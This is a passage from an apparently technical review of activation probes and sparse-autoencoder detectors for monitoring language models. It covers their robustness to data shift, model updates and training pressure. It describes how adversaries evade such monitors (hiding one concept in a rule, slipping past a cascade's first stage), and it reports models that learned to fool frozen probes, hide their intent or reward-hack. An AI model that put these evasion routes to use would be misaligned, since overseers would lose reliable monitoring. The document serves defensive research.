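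Sparse features compared less favourably with raw activations when the test data differed from the training data. Tillman and Mossing trained classifiers for harassment and violence on English text or multi-turn conversations, then tested them on other languages or formats. In two of these four cases, SAE features did worse than a last-token probe that had similar accuracy on familiar data. Asking the monitored model whether the text contained the harmful content, then applying a probe to the activations at the end of the question, generalised better. This takes extra computation, but it prompts the model to gather the relevant information in one place.

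Kantamneni and colleagues also found that classifiers using raw activations often did better than SAE classifiers on eight datasets with shifts such as translated text or fictional characters in place of historical figures. Across all 113 datasets, letting developers choose SAE classifiers as well brought no consistent benefit, even with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

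On average, SAE features weren't better than raw activations for noisy data, but one dataset suggests when a few features might help. Its sentences were labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and the majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, a single SAE feature agreed with the language models more often than a probe on raw activations did. A classifier with one feature has little capacity to learn errors in the labels.

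The SAE's training data probably matters too. Bricken and colleagues gave theirs extra text about biology, and its features did well on synthetic requests that had been translated or encoded, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90 for raw activations. Raw activations did slightly better on prompts that people had written. The apparent conflict with the "living room" result may arise because a feature for a dangerous pathogen covers several languages in an SAE trained for the purpose, while a general SAE has a separate feature for an English phrase. The comparison also put raw activations at a disadvantage because, according to Kantamneni and colleagues, their classifier took the maximum of each entry, a method that works poorly for raw activations.

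Smith and colleagues also improved their SAE by training it further on chat conversations, but not enough to match the probe. They found that a probe on the SAE's reconstruction usually did slightly worse than one on the original activation, so the features lacked some useful information, however well a classifier combined them. Bricken and colleagues recovered the lost performance in one case by giving the classifier information from the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. Surprisingly, a classifier that used only the residual did about as well as one that used only the features. This may be because the SAE's penalty on active features makes it underestimate their strength, which would leave traces of every feature in the residual.

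The clearest positive result comes from a commercial system described in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), which detects names, addresses and other personal data in messages to the Japanese company's AI agents. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, trained the detector only on synthetic messages to protect users' privacy. The detector reads a separate 8-billion-parameter Llama model that processes the same messages. On real messages, the classifier that used SAE features had higher recall than those that used raw activations, including attention probes, and Rakuten deployed it.

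Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from those of earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger, and the SAE had an unusually small dictionary, which may have kept it from splitting concepts into overly specific features. The task also required a decision about every token, and many messages were in Japanese. On English data alone, raw activations did no worse than SAE features. Goodfire's most striking result, an F1 score of 96% against 51%, compares the SAE classifier with asking the same Llama model for the answer, not with raw activations. A smaller text classifier trained for the task matched the SAE classifier at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and did better when partial matches counted.

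| Study | What the SAE classifier reads | What the raw-activation classifier reads | Shift | Better on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Maximum over the prompt | Maximum of each entry | Translation and encoding | SAE features |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last token | Last token | Language, names, harder examples | Raw activations in many cases |
| Smith and colleagues | Maximum or one fixed token | Maximum or one fixed token | New sources and jailbreaks | Raw activations |
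| Tillman and Mossing | Maximum over the text | Last token | Language and format | Raw activations in two of four cases |
| Goodfire | Every token | Every token, with or without attention | Synthetic to real messages | SAE features |

A developer who already has a good SAE for the monitored model can try its features with little extra work. The evidence doesn't justify training an SAE expecting its features to generalise better. Any comparison should include a raw-activation probe that reads the whole text.

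### Neurons and rules

A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP, and developers can use neurons as inputs to a detector without training an SAE. This avoids the SAE's reconstruction errors, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Bricken and colleagues considered neurons the next best tool after SAE features for finding accidental cues, though less specific and harder to interpret. On another task, separating different facts about geography, neurons did better than SAE features in a 2024 study by Chaudhary and Geiger, which Kantamneni and colleagues cite. Neither result shows how well a detector built on neurons would withstand an adversary.

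Rules over concepts, such as GAVEL's, are readable in a different way and can reduce false alarms. If two concepts each caused false alarms in 5% of harmless conversations, independently of each other, a rule requiring both would cause them in 0.25%.

Because a rule needs all of its necessary parts to be detected, an adversary can evade it by hiding any one of them. Hiding the "create content" concept disables GAVEL's phishing rule, however clearly the other concepts appear. The rule's other part needs only one of three concepts, so an adversary who targets that part must hide every one of the three that is present. A tester should therefore try to hide each necessary part of a rule separately and report the worst result. GAVEL's concept detector is a small network trained on activations, so readable rules don't remove the weaknesses that other activation-based classifiers have. GAVEL also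 misses harmful conversations that don't match any rule, even if the detector recognises every concept in them.

GAVEL usually counts a concept as present if it appears anywhere in a conversation, which makes evasion harder but raises the risk of false alarms in long conversations. Suppose a harmful conversation shows a concept in five messages, and the detector has an independent 50% chance of recognising it in each. It will recognise the concept at least once 97% of the time, so the adversary has to hide it throughout. But if the detector also has an independent 2% chance of wrongly detecting each of two concepts in any harmless message, it will wrongly detect both in about 40% of harmless conversations that are 50 messages long. If the rule required both concepts in the same message, the figure would be about 2%. Real errors aren't independent, so actual rates will differ, but testers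 should still measure false alarms separately for short and long conversations.

### Putting an SAE inside the model

An SAE's tendency to discard information might also be useful. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) tried to make jailbreaks less effective by replacing each activation at one layer of a language model with an SAE's reconstruction, which the remaining layers then processed. This defense doesn't flag anything, so the results measure jailbreak success, not recall.

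On Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, attacks developed against the ordinary model succeeded 77.3% of the time on that model. With an SAE at layer 20, success depended on how many features the SAE kept active:

| Features active per token | Success of the transferred attacks |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

Sparser SAEs removed more of the attack, but the lost information can also affect the model's safety training. With an SAE at layer 5, transferred attacks succeeded only 0.9% of the time, but the model complied more often with harmful requests that contained no attack (12.2% of the time). At layer 35, transferred attacks still succeeded 51.4% of the time. The researchers consider intermediate layers the best compromise.

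Attacks developed directly against the protected models were more successful. Across six models, adding the SAE lowered the median success rate of one attack method from 55.0% to 19.05% and that of a second from 19.35% to 9.7%. The paper's text calls these attacks adaptive, but a figure caption describes the same numbers as results of transferred attacks, so the comparison warrants some caution.

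Saiyed and colleagues also let the search run three times as long. Attacks developed on the ordinary models didn't become more successful against the protected ones, but attacks developed on the protected Llama model went from 24% to 64% success against the ordinary version. The shorter searches had evidently missed the strongest attacks, so the protection against an adversary who searches longer may be weaker than the median of 19.05% suggests.

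The measured success rates also depended on the grader. On a set of existing jailbreaks, the average success rate was 23.2% without the SAE and 16.0% with it, according to one grading model. With a second grading model, the reduction was much smaller, from 44.8% to 41.4%. A method that only checked for refusals counted about 96–97% of the attempts as successes, with or without the SAE.

Automatically generated attacks from different models activated similar SAE features. The number of shared features divided by the total number of distinct features across both sets averaged 0.36 for pairs of attacks, compared with 0.09 for attacks paired with random text. A detector could look for these shared features as a sign of an unusual input. However, random text is an easy comparison, and computer code, misspelled messages or mixed languages might activate some of the same features. An adversary who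 knew about the detector could also look for attacks that avoid these features.

### Who the adversary was trying to evade

Only some of these studies involved an adversary who adapted to the system under test:

| Study | What the adversary adapted to | Was it a detector of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SAE features | No, the study measured changes in features |
| Bricken and colleagues | An accidental cue in the feature-based classifier | Yes, but with one simple attack |
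| Saiyed and colleagues | A model with an SAE inside | No |
| Smith and colleagues | Nothing, the jailbreaks were fixed | Yes |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, Tillman and Mossing, Goodfire | Nothing | Some of the classifiers were |

Bricken and colleagues came closest to an adaptive test of a safety detector built on SAE features. They showed that the detector could fail badly, but the same attack also defeated the raw-activation classifier, so the result gives no reason to prefer either.

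A tester could compare how hard the two kinds of classifier are to evade by training one on SAE features and one on raw activations, using the same examples, and attacking each with equal effort. For a top-k SAE, the attacks should include changes that strengthen unrelated features and changes that weaken harm-related ones. A third classifier, trained on the SAE's values before the top-k step, would show how much of any difference came from features switching off.

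## When the monitored model or its serving setup changes

Every result so far applies to one version of one model. Developers retrain their models, compress them to save memory and move them to new hardware, but the detector's weights stay the same unless someone refits them.

### How a change can break a probe

A probe's weights depend on what each position in the activation vector happens to represent, and this comes from one model's training. Take a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 that raises an alarm above 0. In the original model, harmful texts have the activation (2, 1) and harmless ones (−2, 1), so they score 2 and −2. An update could then do any of the following:

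| Effect of the update | Harmful text | Harmless text | Scores | What would fix the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both activations shift by (−3, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−5, 1) | −1 and −5 | A new threshold |
| Both turn by 90° | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) | −1 and −1 | New weights |
| The difference disappears | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 and 0 | Nothing at this layer |

After the shift, the old probe misses every harmful text, although its AUROC is still 1. After the turn, its AUROC is 0.5, but a new probe with weights (0, 1) would separate the texts perfectly. A tester can therefore tell these cases apart by measuring the old probe's recall at the old threshold, its AUROC, and the AUROC of a new probe.

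### Batch size and numerical precision

The same model can produce slightly different activations for the same text. Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions.

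Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts and three number formats. Float32 is the most precise format. Float16 and bfloat16 take half the memory, and bfloat16 rounds about eight times more coarsely than float16. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages and tested each one under the other settings.

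In bfloat16, changing only the batch size typically moved an activation by 0.5% to 1.3% of its length. Based on the earlier calculation for random shifts, a shift this small should hardly change a linear probe's score. The real noise was not quite random, since it was larger in directions where the texts also varied more. Even so, when the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their decisions changed, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. In float32, changing the batch size changed no decisions in 201,960 comparisons.

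Rounding matters more once the model starts writing, because it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and everything after that token may differ. In bfloat16, a different batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts. By the 20th token, the two runs differed for 25% of texts. The table shows how often a probe's decision changed, averaged over all pairs of settings.

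| Token that the probe reads | All texts | Generated tokens matched | Generated tokens differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The decisions changed almost equally often in each direction, so at the 20th token accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points. The changes mainly affected texts close to the threshold. A tester who compares only accuracy or AUROC would miss most of the changed decisions.

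A harmful reply that escaped the detector once may therefore not appear again in a repeat test, so testers should save the exact reply and score it under fixed settings. Real safety detectors may also be more sensitive to setup changes than these probes, because spam and film reviews are easy to classify and leave few texts near the threshold. Busy servers also use batches larger than 16.

When Gemma-3-4B was run in float16, some values exceeded the largest number the format can hold, and 80% of the stored activations were no longer valid numbers. In most programming languages, checking whether an invalid number is above a threshold returns "false", so a detector could stop raising alarms without any error message. The software running the detector should check for invalid values explicitly.

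### Quantisation and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, then applied them unchanged to versions of those models with updated weights. The updates included quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. They also included QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantised model.

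| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, several methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, extra weights kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, extra weights merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast may arise because quantisation is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. The sandbagging probe that had learned to detect fine-tuning also suggests that fine-tuning can leave a strong trace in activations.

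The drop in performance also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling XSTest's unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming. Recall fell more than AUROC. For harmful requests, the median loss across all updates was 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate.

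These percentages come from fewer independent experiments than cases. In the main comparison, each model had only three LoRA training runs and one QLoRA run, and Duan tested each run with many layers, detectors and probes. The QLoRA run used only safety data, whereas the LoRA figures average over safety, privacy and general training, so QLoRA's worse result may be partly due to the data rather than quantisation.

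The information usually survived. In 42 cases, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation x′ back to the old one. The old probe then computes

score = w·(Ax′) + b

In the example with the 90° turn, A would turn the activations back. For personal data, where AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, the repair brought it to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. All 111 cases that needed repair met Duan's criterion, but it required only regaining half the lost AUROC or reaching 0.70. A developer would still have to check recall and false alarms at the threshold in use. The method also requires the old model or its stored activations, so it's worth saving activations for a fixed set of texts before every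 update.

### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a larger change to the model did not ruin most probes, although Duan's results might suggest it would. For each of four base models, it tested a successor that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled by training on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. It also tested the chat model from the base model's own developer. The table gives AUROC on XSTest for the base model's probe (old) and for one trained on the successor (new).

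| Base model | Old probe, base model | Old probe, distilled | New probe, distilled | Old probe, chat | New probe, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The old probes scored at most 0.011 lower than they had on the base model, and 0.006 to 0.033 lower than new probes. On OR-Bench, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

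The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. If a turn of θ were the only cause of lost accuracy, and the two groups of activations were round clouds of equal size, an old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. For the distilled models that would be 82% to 86%, but the probes kept 88% to 98%, possibly because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect the probe's output. The size of the angle also didn't predict which probes would lose accuracy, so measuring the angle can't replace testing the probe.

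The probes' false-alarm rates rose after distillation, even though their AUROC stayed stable. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

The two studies agree more than they seem to. Both used XSTest, and the XSTest probes were the most stable of the four kinds Duan tested. Duan also tested six fixed layers, including shallow ones, while the distillation study chose layers where the probe worked well. A probe for personal data might not remain as accurate after distillation as the probes in that study did.

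### Moving a detector to an unrelated model

A successor inherits much of its base model's internal arrangement, but a model trained from scratch does not. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models' activations have the same length.

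Their solution is to describe each text by its relation to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. Both models process the anchors, and the detector reads only the angles between the new text's activation and each anchor's activation:

r(x) = (angle from x to a₁, angle from x to a₂, …)

Suppose the activations for two anchors point at 0° and 90°, and those for a new text point at 30°. The text's description is its angles to the two anchors, (30°, 60°). If another model rotates all of these activations by 50°, the anchors point at 50° and 140° and the text at 80°, so the description is still (30°, 60°). Bakker and Louizos join the activations of all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they don't have to choose matching layers in different models.

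For the safety tests, Llama Guard 3 labelled the models' replies to prompts from two collections, and the probes had to predict those labels. The anchors were the 600 training prompts. Each of six models was treated in turn as the new model, and the researchers chose among the other five models' probes without using the new model's labels. They then tested three models outside this group.

| Monitored model | AUROC, BeaverTails | AUROC, Toxic-chat |
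|---|---|---|
| Original six, anchor-based probe trained on the same model | 0.949 | 0.875 |
| Original six, transferred probe | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo-3-7B, transferred probe | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B, transferred probe | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, transferred probe | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Among the original six models, transferred probes kept an average of 85% of the above-chance AUROC, but recall at a 10% false positive rate fell more. The BeaverTails figures for the three outside models are very uncertain, because only 1.0% to 4.8% of their replies to the 200 test prompts were unsafe, or about 2 to 10 replies per model.

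Transfer can also fail when the new model contains the information the probe needs. In predicting whether a maths solution would be correct, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. A developer needs labelled examples from the new model, at least to test whether a transferred detector works. The method may be more useful for updates to the same model. In a test modelled on Duan's, anchor-based probes held up better than ordinary ones after quantisation and fine-tuning.

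### Training a model against its detector

The changes described so far damage a detector by accident. A developer could also use the detector's score in training, penalising the model whenever the score is high. The model might then learn to keep the score low while still giving harmful replies, which would make the detector useless without making the model safer. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, has called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique".

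In June 2025, Gupta and Jenner reported that models trained against detectors learned to evade some of them but not others. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that evasion can also emerge in a realistic coding environment. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that a little training against a detector that reads agents' written reasoning improved the agents, but too much taught them to hide their intent.

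*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) argues that the problem comes from leaving the detector unchanged. In its training loop, the model answers a mix of prompts and a probe scores the activations for each reply. Training then updates the model to lower those scores, while a second loss term keeps its answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones. After each update, the researchers run a fixed set of labelled replies through the updated model and continue training the probe on the new activations, so that the probe keeps up with changes in the model.

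The researchers applied this to Mistral 7B and to a version of Llama 3 8B whose ability to refuse had been removed. They measured harmful compliance with StrongREJECT, scored here from 0 to 1. With a frozen probe, the training penalty fell to zero, but harmfulness stayed above 0.40 for every model and type of probe. The activations of harmful and harmless replies had shifted together, moving the harmful ones across the boundary to the harmless side, as in the first row of the example table. Continuously updated probes reduced harmfulness substantially, and the selected models kept at least 95% of their original performance on tests of knowledge, maths and following instructions.

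The models openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Instead, they changed the subject, gave useless instructions or produced broken text, which was especially common with Mistral. When asked how to make a bomb, the trained Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Results on honesty were better. Under pressure to lie, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of them, and its replies stayed coherent.

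New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty after training. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. But new probes also reached 0.85 to 0.90 on the models trained against frozen probes, and those models remained harmful. A new probe's success therefore doesn't show that the training improved the model's behaviour.

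The harmfulness probes in this check also read replies from an existing collection, not ones the trained model had written. A model that understands text will probably still represent harm in what it reads. It is harder to know whether a new probe would catch the trained model's own harmful replies, for example after a successful jailbreak. The researchers tested two automated attacks and found that updated probes often made the models more resistant, but they acknowledge that the attacks weren't adapted to their method.

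These results count against a complete ban on such training, but they don't remove the worry. The runs lasted only 30 to 50 steps, and OpenAI saw hidden intent appear under heavier training. Ordinary fine-tuning also makes probes fail, so measuring how much of the damage comes from the probe's penalty requires a comparison with a second model trained on the same data without the penalty.

### Probes for reward hacking

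Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. Models learn it during training, so that is an obvious time to use a detector. *Steering RL Training* compares penalising the attempts that a detector flags with leaving them out of the training update. Leaving them out gives the model no penalty to avoid, but hacks that the detector misses still earn a reward, so some pressure to evade the detector probably remains.

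Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for this purpose. The company tested three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its examples range from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently, so not all involve tampering. The probe's direction is a difference of means computed from simple, artificial coding examples. To check what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. These included passages about computers built to do well only in speed tests and about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information.

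Goodfire reports that the probes generalise well beyond these examples and catch cases that language models miss when they read the agent's written reasoning. It suggests using alarms to pause a run or to find broken tasks before training continues, and says research into how such interventions affect reward hacking is ongoing. The probes detected hacks in finished models, which doesn't show that they would still work if they were part of the training.

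If the interventions succeed, hacks will become rarer and a smaller share of alarms will be correct, so false alarms will matter more. Any test of such probes should also compare them with simple checks of the output. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small experiment with a planted bug in the scoring program, probes detected hacks almost perfectly, but so did methods such as searching the output for certain strings. The model had learned only obvious hacks, so this result is weak evidence about subtler ones.

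### When to test again

Duan recommends testing detectors again after every fine-tuning and making at least a quick check after quantisation. The other results suggest a fuller schedule:

| Change | What to test before using the detector again | If the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, hardware or number format | Score saved texts under both settings, compare every decision, and look for invalid numbers | Fix the numerical settings or move the threshold |
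| Quantisation | The same, plus recall and false alarms at the current threshold | Reset the threshold, then refit if necessary |
| Fine-tuning, including LoRA and QLoRA | Recall and false alarms for every detector, on all fixed test sets | Map the activations back, or train a new probe |
| Distilled or chat successor | The same, with particular attention to harmless prompts that sound alarming | Reset the threshold or train a new probe |
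| Unrelated model | Everything, using labelled examples from the new model | Train a new probe |
| Training against the detector | The model's behaviour, judged without the detector, and new probes on replies that the model itself wrote | Stop using the score in training, and don't rely on the old detector |
| A new probe, threshold or activation map | All fixed tests, followed by a new adaptive test | Revise the detector and repeat both |

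The rule of three gives a rough sample size for the check of saved texts. If the detector's decision changes on none of 3,000 varied texts, the true rate of changed decisions is probably below 0.1%. The set should also include extra texts that score close to the threshold, counted separately, because their decisions are the first to change.

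## Strengthening a detector and combining it with others

Matched negatives, varied training data and better rules for combining token scores improve a detector before deployment. Continuous updates can keep a probe accurate while training changes the model. People will still find attacks that get past the detector. The developer can then retrain it on those attacks, use more computation on difficult cases, keep part of the detector secret, change the monitored model, or add a second detector.

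### Retraining on newly found failures

When someone discovers a new kind of attack, the developer may have only a handful of examples of it but as many harmless conversations as it needs. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, a 2025 workshop paper posted online in October 2026, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested how well probes learn under these conditions. They trained probes to recognise spam emails from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and dishonest answers from those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained some probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and others on the same few positives and a large set of negatives (1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers).

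The linear probes were trained with extra weight on the rare class. With 5 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, for example, each spam email counted 350 times as much as an ordinary one. This table shows how much the extra negatives added on average for the five best probes. The last two rows give results for the email probes on text messages.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
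|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The difference-of-means probe gives a rough idea of why extra negatives help most when positives are scarce. Suppose the activations of each class have variance σ² in some direction. The average of n examples then has variance σ²/n, and the probe's weight in that direction has variance

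σ²/n₊ + σ²/n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 5 of each, this is 0.4σ². With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives it is about 0.2σ², the same as with 10 of each. So for this kind of probe, unlimited negatives are worth at most a doubling of both classes. Once there are 100 positives, the variance is small either way.

The lower recall on text messages suggests that a probe fitted closely to harmless examples from one source may do worse on another, so the developer should take harmless examples from several sources.

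Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam based on the few real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of spam examples this way worked best, raising recall by 10.4 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number 10- or 20-fold made the probes worse, possibly because they learned the language model's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar to each other.

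These results are encouraging for quick repairs, but spam is much easier to recognise than a disguised request for a weapon. The researchers also removed examples that the monitored model had misclassified. No adversary adapted to the retrained probes, though one would after a real repair.

### Spending more computation on difficult cases

A linear probe adds up separate pieces of evidence, while harm can depend on a combination. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe with terms that respond to combinations:

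score = b + w·x + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·x)² + Σ μᵣ(vᵣ·x)³ + …

Squaring uᵣ·x multiplies the entries of the activation in pairs, so the squared terms can respond to two signals that occur together. Likewise, the cubed terms can respond to three. Training adds one power at a time and keeps the earlier ones fixed, so the developer can stop the calculation after any power. Stopping after the first leaves an ordinary linear probe.

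In use, the detector converts the score so far into a probability with a sigmoid function and stops once that probability is clear enough, for example below 0.3 or above 0.7. If a prompt has a linear score of 3, its probability is 0.95 and the detector raises an alarm immediately. If the linear score is 0.2, the probability is 0.55, so the detector also computes the squared terms. If these add −2, the score falls to −1.8 and the probability to 0.14, and the detector stops without raising an alarm.

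The extra terms require little computation. With 64 vectors for each power and activations of 4,096 numbers, the version with five powers needs about 1.05 million multiply-and-add operations, 257 times as many as the linear probe. But it performs them only once per prompt, because it averages the activations first. Since the detector stops early on most prompts, Oldfield and colleagues got nearly the full version's accuracy with little more computation than a linear probe uses.

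The gains were also small. The tests covered four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters and used WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts that includes many adversarial ones. The full version raised the F1 score by 0.04 to 1.35 percentage points over a linear probe. The linear probes scored 10 to 12 points lower on the official test set than on held-out training data, a much larger difference than the gain from the extra terms. Adding more terms didn't always help, and averaging over tokens probably leaves the detector weak on long prompts. The main results don't include an adversary who adapted to the detector.

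A cascade applies the same idea to separate detectors. Kramár and colleagues used a probe as the first stage and a language model as the second, with two thresholds on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ t₀, raise no alarm;
- if t₀ < s < t₁, let the language model decide;
- if s ≥ t₁, raise an alarm.

If the first stage costs c₁ per prompt, the second costs c₂, and a share f of prompts reaches the second, the average cost is

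c₁ + f·c₂

The probe in the Gemini work cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model, so the fraction of cases deferred, f, determines nearly the whole cost. When the probe deferred about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either detector alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Deferring more cases than the optimal fraction raised the error, presumably because Flash was sometimes wrong on cases where the probe had been confidently right.

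The error bars were wide and overlapped for most of the settings compared. Choosing the best setting from the test results may also have made it look slightly better than it is. The cost saving is therefore much more certain than the accuracy gain.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found a similar effect with a single threshold, where everything that scores above it goes to the second stage. Some of these cascades did slightly better than their strongest classifier alone. This is probably because the two stages made different mistakes, so the first removed many harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged.

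They also point out the weakness of this design: if an attacker can make the first stage confident that a prompt is harmless, the stronger classifier never sees it. Suppose the first stage confidently passes 10% of harmful cases, and the second catches 95% of the rest. The cascade's recall is

0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

If a disguise gets 60% of attacks past the first stage, recall falls to 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, even though the second stage is unchanged. The polynomial detector has the same problem, since a prompt that gets a very low score from the linear term never reaches the other terms. A tester can measure this by running both stages on every attack and recording which stage caused each miss.

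### Hiding the detector behind a secret key

A probe's learned direction is hard to keep secret, so Aremu and colleagues propose activation watermarking, in which the provider picks the direction at random and trains the model to use it.

A secret key generates a random direction for each of several layers. The provider then fine-tunes the monitored model on harmful and harmless replies. Let c be the cosine similarity between a token's activation and the secret direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. For each token, training minimises

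D − λgc for harmful replies, and D + λgc for harmless ones

D measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and λ sets the strength of the watermark. The factor g rises from 0 to 1 over the reply because harm tends to become more explicit towards the end. After training, harmful replies point towards the secret direction and harmless ones point away from it. The detector averages c over the reply, giving later tokens more weight, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

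An adversary who knows the method can build a stand-in detector with another key. But random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the stand-in reads a different direction from the original detector. Aremu and colleagues tested this with one automated attack method, with and without feedback from a stand-in. The table gives the share of harmful replies that each detector missed at a 1% false positive rate.

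| Detector | No feedback from a detector | Feedback from a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary activation probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

Aremu and colleagues emphasise that the watermark's miss rate was 37%, less than half the next-best detector's 79%. The 37% is an average over pairs of keys, with miss rates ranging from 24% to 59%.

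That comparison is less impressive in light of the first column, because feedback from a stand-in made attacks on the watermark less successful, and an adversary could attack without feedback. If the two sets of attacks are comparable and an adversary used the better version against each detector, the watermark would miss 68% of harmful replies and the other three detectors would miss 88% to 93%. On three other kinds of attack made without feedback, the watermark missed between 34% and 67%.

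The fine-tuning changed scores on seven general benchmarks by between +0.1 and −2.2 percentage points, with the largest loss on a programming test. Each new key requires new fine-tuning, so a key is harder to replace than a password. The protection depends on the adversary never learning the deployed detector's decisions. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about services that reveal those decisions by blocking flagged replies.

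A provider can also assign a separate direction to each rule it wants to enforce, which would help a person reviewing an alarm see which rule was probably broken. One test used 20 invented entities, each with its own secret information and its own direction. When a reply revealed an entity's information, the watermark correctly identified the entity 80% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

### Changing the model instead of the detector

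A disguise works by making the model process a harmful request differently from the plain version. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, train the model to remove that difference. They pair each plain request with a disguised version and minimise

Σ ‖h_new(disguised) − h_original(plain)‖²

Here h stands for the activations, and the sum runs over all layers and the last few tokens before the reply. These are usually about six fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's, so they are the same in both versions. The model would normally refuse the plain request, and it learns to start its reply to the disguised one from the same internal state. For prompt injections, the pair is a task with a clean text and the same task with an instruction injected into the text, and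 the model learns to ignore the instruction. A second loss term keeps activations on ordinary prompts close to their original values.

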